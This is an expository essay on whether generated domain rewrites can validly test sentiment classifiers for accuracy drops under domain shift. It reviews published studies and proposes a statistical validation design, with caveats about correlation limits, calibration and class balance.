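Suppose three hypothetical classifiers lose 2, 6 and 12 points of accuracy when they move from kitchen reviews to real airline reviews. On generated rewrites of the kitchen reviews, all three lose 3 points, because the rewrites add airline nouns but keep familiar words of praise and blame. The rewrites are useless as a test because they show the same drop for the best and worst classifiers, though they could still be good training data, since training on them would teach a classifier to ignore the nouns.

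The random rewrites also show that text can be useful for training without being useful for testing. They improved accuracy on the unseen domains nearly as much as DoCoGen did, but a kitchen review with random words replaced would be a poor way to estimate accuracy on restaurant reviews.

### Detectors trained on generated text

Further evidence comes from detectors that flag text unlike a classifier's training data. Such a detector could keep unfamiliar reviews away from the classifier, but training one normally requires examples of unfamiliar text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write these examples, then tested the detectors on real datasets. For comparison, they trained other detectors on real text from those datasets.

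The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts that a detector accepted as familiar when it was set to accept 95% of familiar texts. A lower share is better.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Trained on generated text | Trained on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 10.2% | 0.1% |
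| Online comments | Implied hate speech (ToxiGen) | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Answers about one group of other harms | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot answers about unethical behaviour | Answers about another group of other harms | 66.4% | 50.6% |

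A ninth pair, ordinary chat against reasoning tasks, gave 94.8% detection accuracy with generated text and 95.2% with real text. So generated text can stand in for real text when the two domains differ as much as online comments and maths problems do. When the domains were more alike, generated text was noticeably worse than real text, though still much better than methods that use no unfamiliar examples, the best of which accepted 62% of the SST-2 sentences.

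The film-review row is probably the best guide of the eight, because an airline review is closer to a kitchen review than a maths problem is to an online comment. Even there, the detector's task is easier than the tester's. A detector can recognise an airline review by the word "flight", but a sentiment test has to include the particular phrasings that a kitchen-review classifier misclassifies. The result shows that generated text has many of the surface signs of its domain, but gives little evidence about whether that text causes the same errors as real text.

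### Real shifts are often harmless

Failures on generated text should also be weighed against how often real domain shift seriously reduces performance. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the combinations of training and test data that researchers had been using to study robustness, and fine-tuned 19 models on them. For 14 combinations with a test set from another domain, at least one model scored above 90% on test data from its training domain and lost no more than 3 points on the other domain. In most of these cases, a small model was enough. They argue that little more can be learned about robustness from such combinations.

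Sentiment was one of the tasks on which models did better. The researchers also tested sentiment classifiers on two existing sets of film reviews edited to mislead them. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their original domain, the best scored 94.5% on one set and 95.7% on the edited reviews in the other, losses of 2.1 and 0.3 points. Models that judged whether one sentence follows from another still did badly on many of the challenge sets for that task. These results fit the argument in the 2023 robustness study by Calderon and colleagues that challenge sets overstate the problem of domain shift.

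However, these results are for the best of 19 models. A robust classifier exists for each combination, but the one an airline has bought may be less robust. RoBERTa-large lost only 3 points on average across the sentiment domains in that 2023 study, but nearly 20 in the worst case.

If serious drops are uncommon, many alarms will be false. Suppose 20 of 100 pairings of a classifier with a new domain have a serious drop on real text. A generated test that catches 80% of the serious drops and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless shifts will raise 32 alarms, 16 of them false. If 50 of the pairings had serious drops, the same test would raise 50 alarms, 10 of them false. A tester should therefore want more confirmation of an alarm for a good classifier and a nearby domain than for a weak classifier and a distant domain.

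*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested pretrained models on 15 datasets from outside the training domains, covering eight language tasks, and found large drops throughout. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2% to 74.6%. But people who labeled samples of the same datasets, after seeing a few examples from the original domain, averaged only 80.1%, so the model trailed them by about 5.5 points. The rest of its 14.6-point drop probably reflects harder texts and debatable labels. The averages also include tasks much harder to transfer than sentiment. For both reasons, these results contradict the findings above less than they first seem to.

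### Comparisons of generated and human-written test sets

The most direct evidence comes from running the same models on generated and human-written versions of a test. Several recent studies do this, mostly for question answering and search.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares questions that language models wrote from documents with questions that people wrote. When Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions, the ranking of the tested models had a correlation of 0.923 with their ranking on the human questions. The correlation between the models' accuracies on the two sets of questions was 0.743 when a group of generators wrote the questions, but only 0.276 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, because its questions were too easy.

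Easy test items weaken the correlation between scores on generated text and scores on real text because models score too similarly on them. If every model gets between 95% and 97%, their ranking is mostly luck. Generated reviews that state their sentiment too plainly would cause this problem in a sentiment test.

Generated benchmarks can also rank models in the wrong order. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares how generated and human benchmarks rank five language models in systems that look up documents before answering. It uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was low or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure, so the generated benchmark sometimes gave higher scores to models that did worse on the human one. However, five models make only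 ten pairs, so reversing six is enough to make tau negative. Each benchmark also had only about 100 questions, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

Rahmani and Ramineni (2025) are more optimistic about rankings. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, they studied tests of search engines in which language models wrote the queries, the relevance labels or both. The resulting bias could be significant when measuring a system's absolute performance, but mattered less when comparing systems. If the same holds for text classifiers, generated examples would be better for helping an airline choose between two classifiers than for estimating how many complaints one will miss.

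Tests can also agree on one measure and disagree on another. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports how 13 models handled 27 natural conflicts and 282 synthetic ones. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, and the difference was not significant. Average faithfulness, which usually means how closely an answer keeps to the documents provided, fell from 0.827 to 0.684, and that difference was highly significant. The paper treats the first result as successful replication, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two tests are equally hard. With only 27 natural items, replacing a few could move the average by several points. Comparing averages over all 13 models also doesn't show whether the synthetic items rank the models correctly.

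Fewer studies look at classification. The company Diabolocom describes a study that compares models' scores and rankings on generated and real data, using six datasets for intent detection, text similarity and named-entity recognition (finding names in text). Performance on generated data reflected performance on real data well for intent detection, the simplest of the tasks and the one most like sentiment classification, but less well for named-entity recognition.

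None of these studies tests sentiment classifiers on a new domain, and none uses rewrites that keep the sentiment and change the subject. Their results make it plausible that text from a good generator could give a useful ranking of sentiment classifiers. They also show that text from one generator can rank classifiers well while text from another ranks them badly on the same kind of task, so a tester can't assume that a correlation found with one generator will hold for a different one.

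### How to validate a generated test

The missing study would not be difficult to run, because labelled reviews already exist for many domains. Yang and colleagues, for instance, pair the SST-2 training set with real reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The kitchen-to-airline case could use the collection of Amazon and airline reviews from the 2023 robustness study. A reasonable design would be:

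1. Train a few dozen classifiers on kitchen reviews, using different model families and amounts of training data. Copies that differ only in their random starting point tend to behave alike, so they add less information than their number suggests.
2. Choose at least five or six target domains, some close to kitchen products and some distant, with several hundred labelled real reviews in each.
3. Fix the generator, the prompts and the filters before running any classifier on the real target reviews. The generator may see unlabelled target reviews, as it would in practice.
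4. Have people check the labels of both test sets by the same procedure.
5. Measure both drops for every classifier $c$ and domain $d$. With $A_c$ for accuracy, these are

$$G_{cd} = A_c(\text{kitchen rewrites}) - A_c(\text{rewrites into } d),$$
$$R_{cd} = A_c(\text{real kitchen reviews}) - A_c(\text{real reviews from } d).$$

The real kitchen reviews in $R_{cd}$ should be different from the ones used to make the rewrites. If both tests use the same reviews, a classifier that happens to do well on them will show a larger drop on both, which will create a correlation unrelated to the target domain.

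It would be a mistake to put all the pairs $(G_{cd}, R_{cd})$ into one correlation. Here are some invented drops, in percentage points, for three classifiers and two domains:

| Classifier | Electronics, generated | Electronics, real | Airline, generated | Airline, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The correlation is 0.92 over all six pairs, but −1 within each domain, because the classifier that does best on generated text always does worst on real text. The high overall correlation reflects only that airlines are harder than electronics. A software company could use the generated test to decide which customers to warn, but an airline using it to choose a classifier would pick the wrong one. The study should therefore report the correlation across domains for each classifier and the correlation across classifiers for each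 domain.

#### What the generated test has to beat

A generated test is worth the effort only if it predicts drops in accuracy on real text better than a simpler measure does. For comparisons across classifiers, that simpler measure is accuracy in the training domain. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between accuracy inside and outside the training domain for most text classification tasks. Across the 19 models for which they list averages over all eight tasks, the correlation works out at 0.96. A generated test could therefore correlate strongly with real accuracy just because some classifiers are better in general.

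Drops in accuracy are harder to predict than accuracy itself. In the same list, in-domain accuracy correlates at only about −0.5 with the number of points lost, so better models tend to lose less, with many exceptions. This is a good reason for validation studies to correlate drops rather than raw accuracies.

Comparing word frequencies between domains takes little compute, and in the 2023 robustness study it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop in performance on the target domain. If rewrites don't predict the drop better than that, the company can use word counts to decide when to warn its customers.

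#### How high the correlation could be

Even a perfect generated test won't have a correlation of 1 with the real one, because both have sampling error. Suppose the true drops of the classifiers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the error in each measured drop has a standard deviation of 2 points as well. Only half of the variation in the measured drops is then real, and if the errors are independent, the highest correlation to expect is

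$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{2^2+2^2} \times \frac{2^2}{2^2+2^2}} = 0.5.$$

If larger test sets halve the error, the limit rises to 0.8. Without this calculation, someone could reject a good generator because of a correlation of 0.45.

*BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a way to find the limit from the data. The method repeatedly draws two random samples from the same real benchmark, ranks the models on each, and checks how well the two rankings agree. For the airline, rankings from two samples of real reviews might have a correlation of 0.6. If rankings from the rewrites and from real reviews have a correlation of 0.55, the rewrites are nearly as good for ranking the models as another sample of real reviews of the same size.

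The number of classifiers also limits how precisely the correlation can be estimated. A correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9 with 12 independent classifiers, and about 0.5 to 0.8 with 40. A comparison of five models is less precise still, which is another reason not to read much into it.

Classifiers that learned from generated text could have an advantage on the rewrites, so this should also be checked. Wu and colleagues propose an audit that needs only the classifier's outputs. The auditor queries the classifier with a set of texts and compares its average confidence with a threshold, using reference classifiers trained with and without generated text. A classifier that fails the audit should be left out of the panel or analysed separately.

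Finally, the researchers should hold back one domain at a time, fit a line that predicts real drops from generated ones on the remaining domains, and report the line's error on the held-back domain. This matches the airline's situation, since its domain won't be in the study. It also catches an error that a correlation can't. If every generated drop is half the real one, the correlation is perfect, but an airline that takes a generated drop of 5 points at face value will actually lose 10.

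#### A smaller check for one airline

An airline that won't train 40 classifiers can still label 200 of its own reviews. If the classifier labels 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, which is small enough to check a predicted drop of 15 points but not one of 3 points.

The airline can also check particular failures. If the rewrites suggest that the classifier doesn't treat "wobbles" as a complaint, the airline can search its thousands of unlabelled reviews for "wobbles", "rattles" and similar words, label 50 of the results, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the complaints among them with its accuracy on a random sample of complaints. If the accuracy is no different, the failure was probably an oddity of the rewrites. If the search finds only three reviews, the failure may be real but is too rare to matter much.

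### What a pass leaves untested

A classifier that passes on airline rewrites may still fail in other industries. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection for judging whether one sentence follows from another, did well on a second collection, SNLI, but struggled with a third, DNLI. Testing only on SNLI would have made them look robust. The software company therefore needs a separate test for each industry its customers work in.

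**A different class balance.** The theorem by Veitch and colleagues assumes that each label makes up the same share of both domains, and rewritten kitchen reviews keep the label proportions of the originals. A different balance can make a classifier less useful even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of compliments. If half of all reviews are complaints, 90% of the reviews it flags are complaints, but if only one review in ten is a complaint, that share falls to 50%.

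**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if, among reviews it gives an 80% chance of being negative, 80% are negative. A test that counts only right and wrong labels ignores this, since a classifier can become much more confident on a new domain without changing a single label. Calibration can also fail because of class balance alone. If a classifier is well calibrated on an even split, and complaints then fall to one in ten, its 80% should be about 31%:

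$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

Domain rewrites imitate honest customers writing about something new, not deliberate attacks such as a seller misspelling words until a classifier accepts a fake review. Gupta and colleagues tested five programs that make such changes, on news classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered text kept its correct label and also got past a second model trained to recognise altered text. This criterion cut TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 model from 94.9% to 6%. The second model had an advantage there because it was trained on TextFooler's own output, and it was less effective against another program, BAE. GPT-4 judged whether the labels had survived, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%. How well a sentiment classifier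 resists such attacks depends a good deal on its protection, which domain rewrites don't test.
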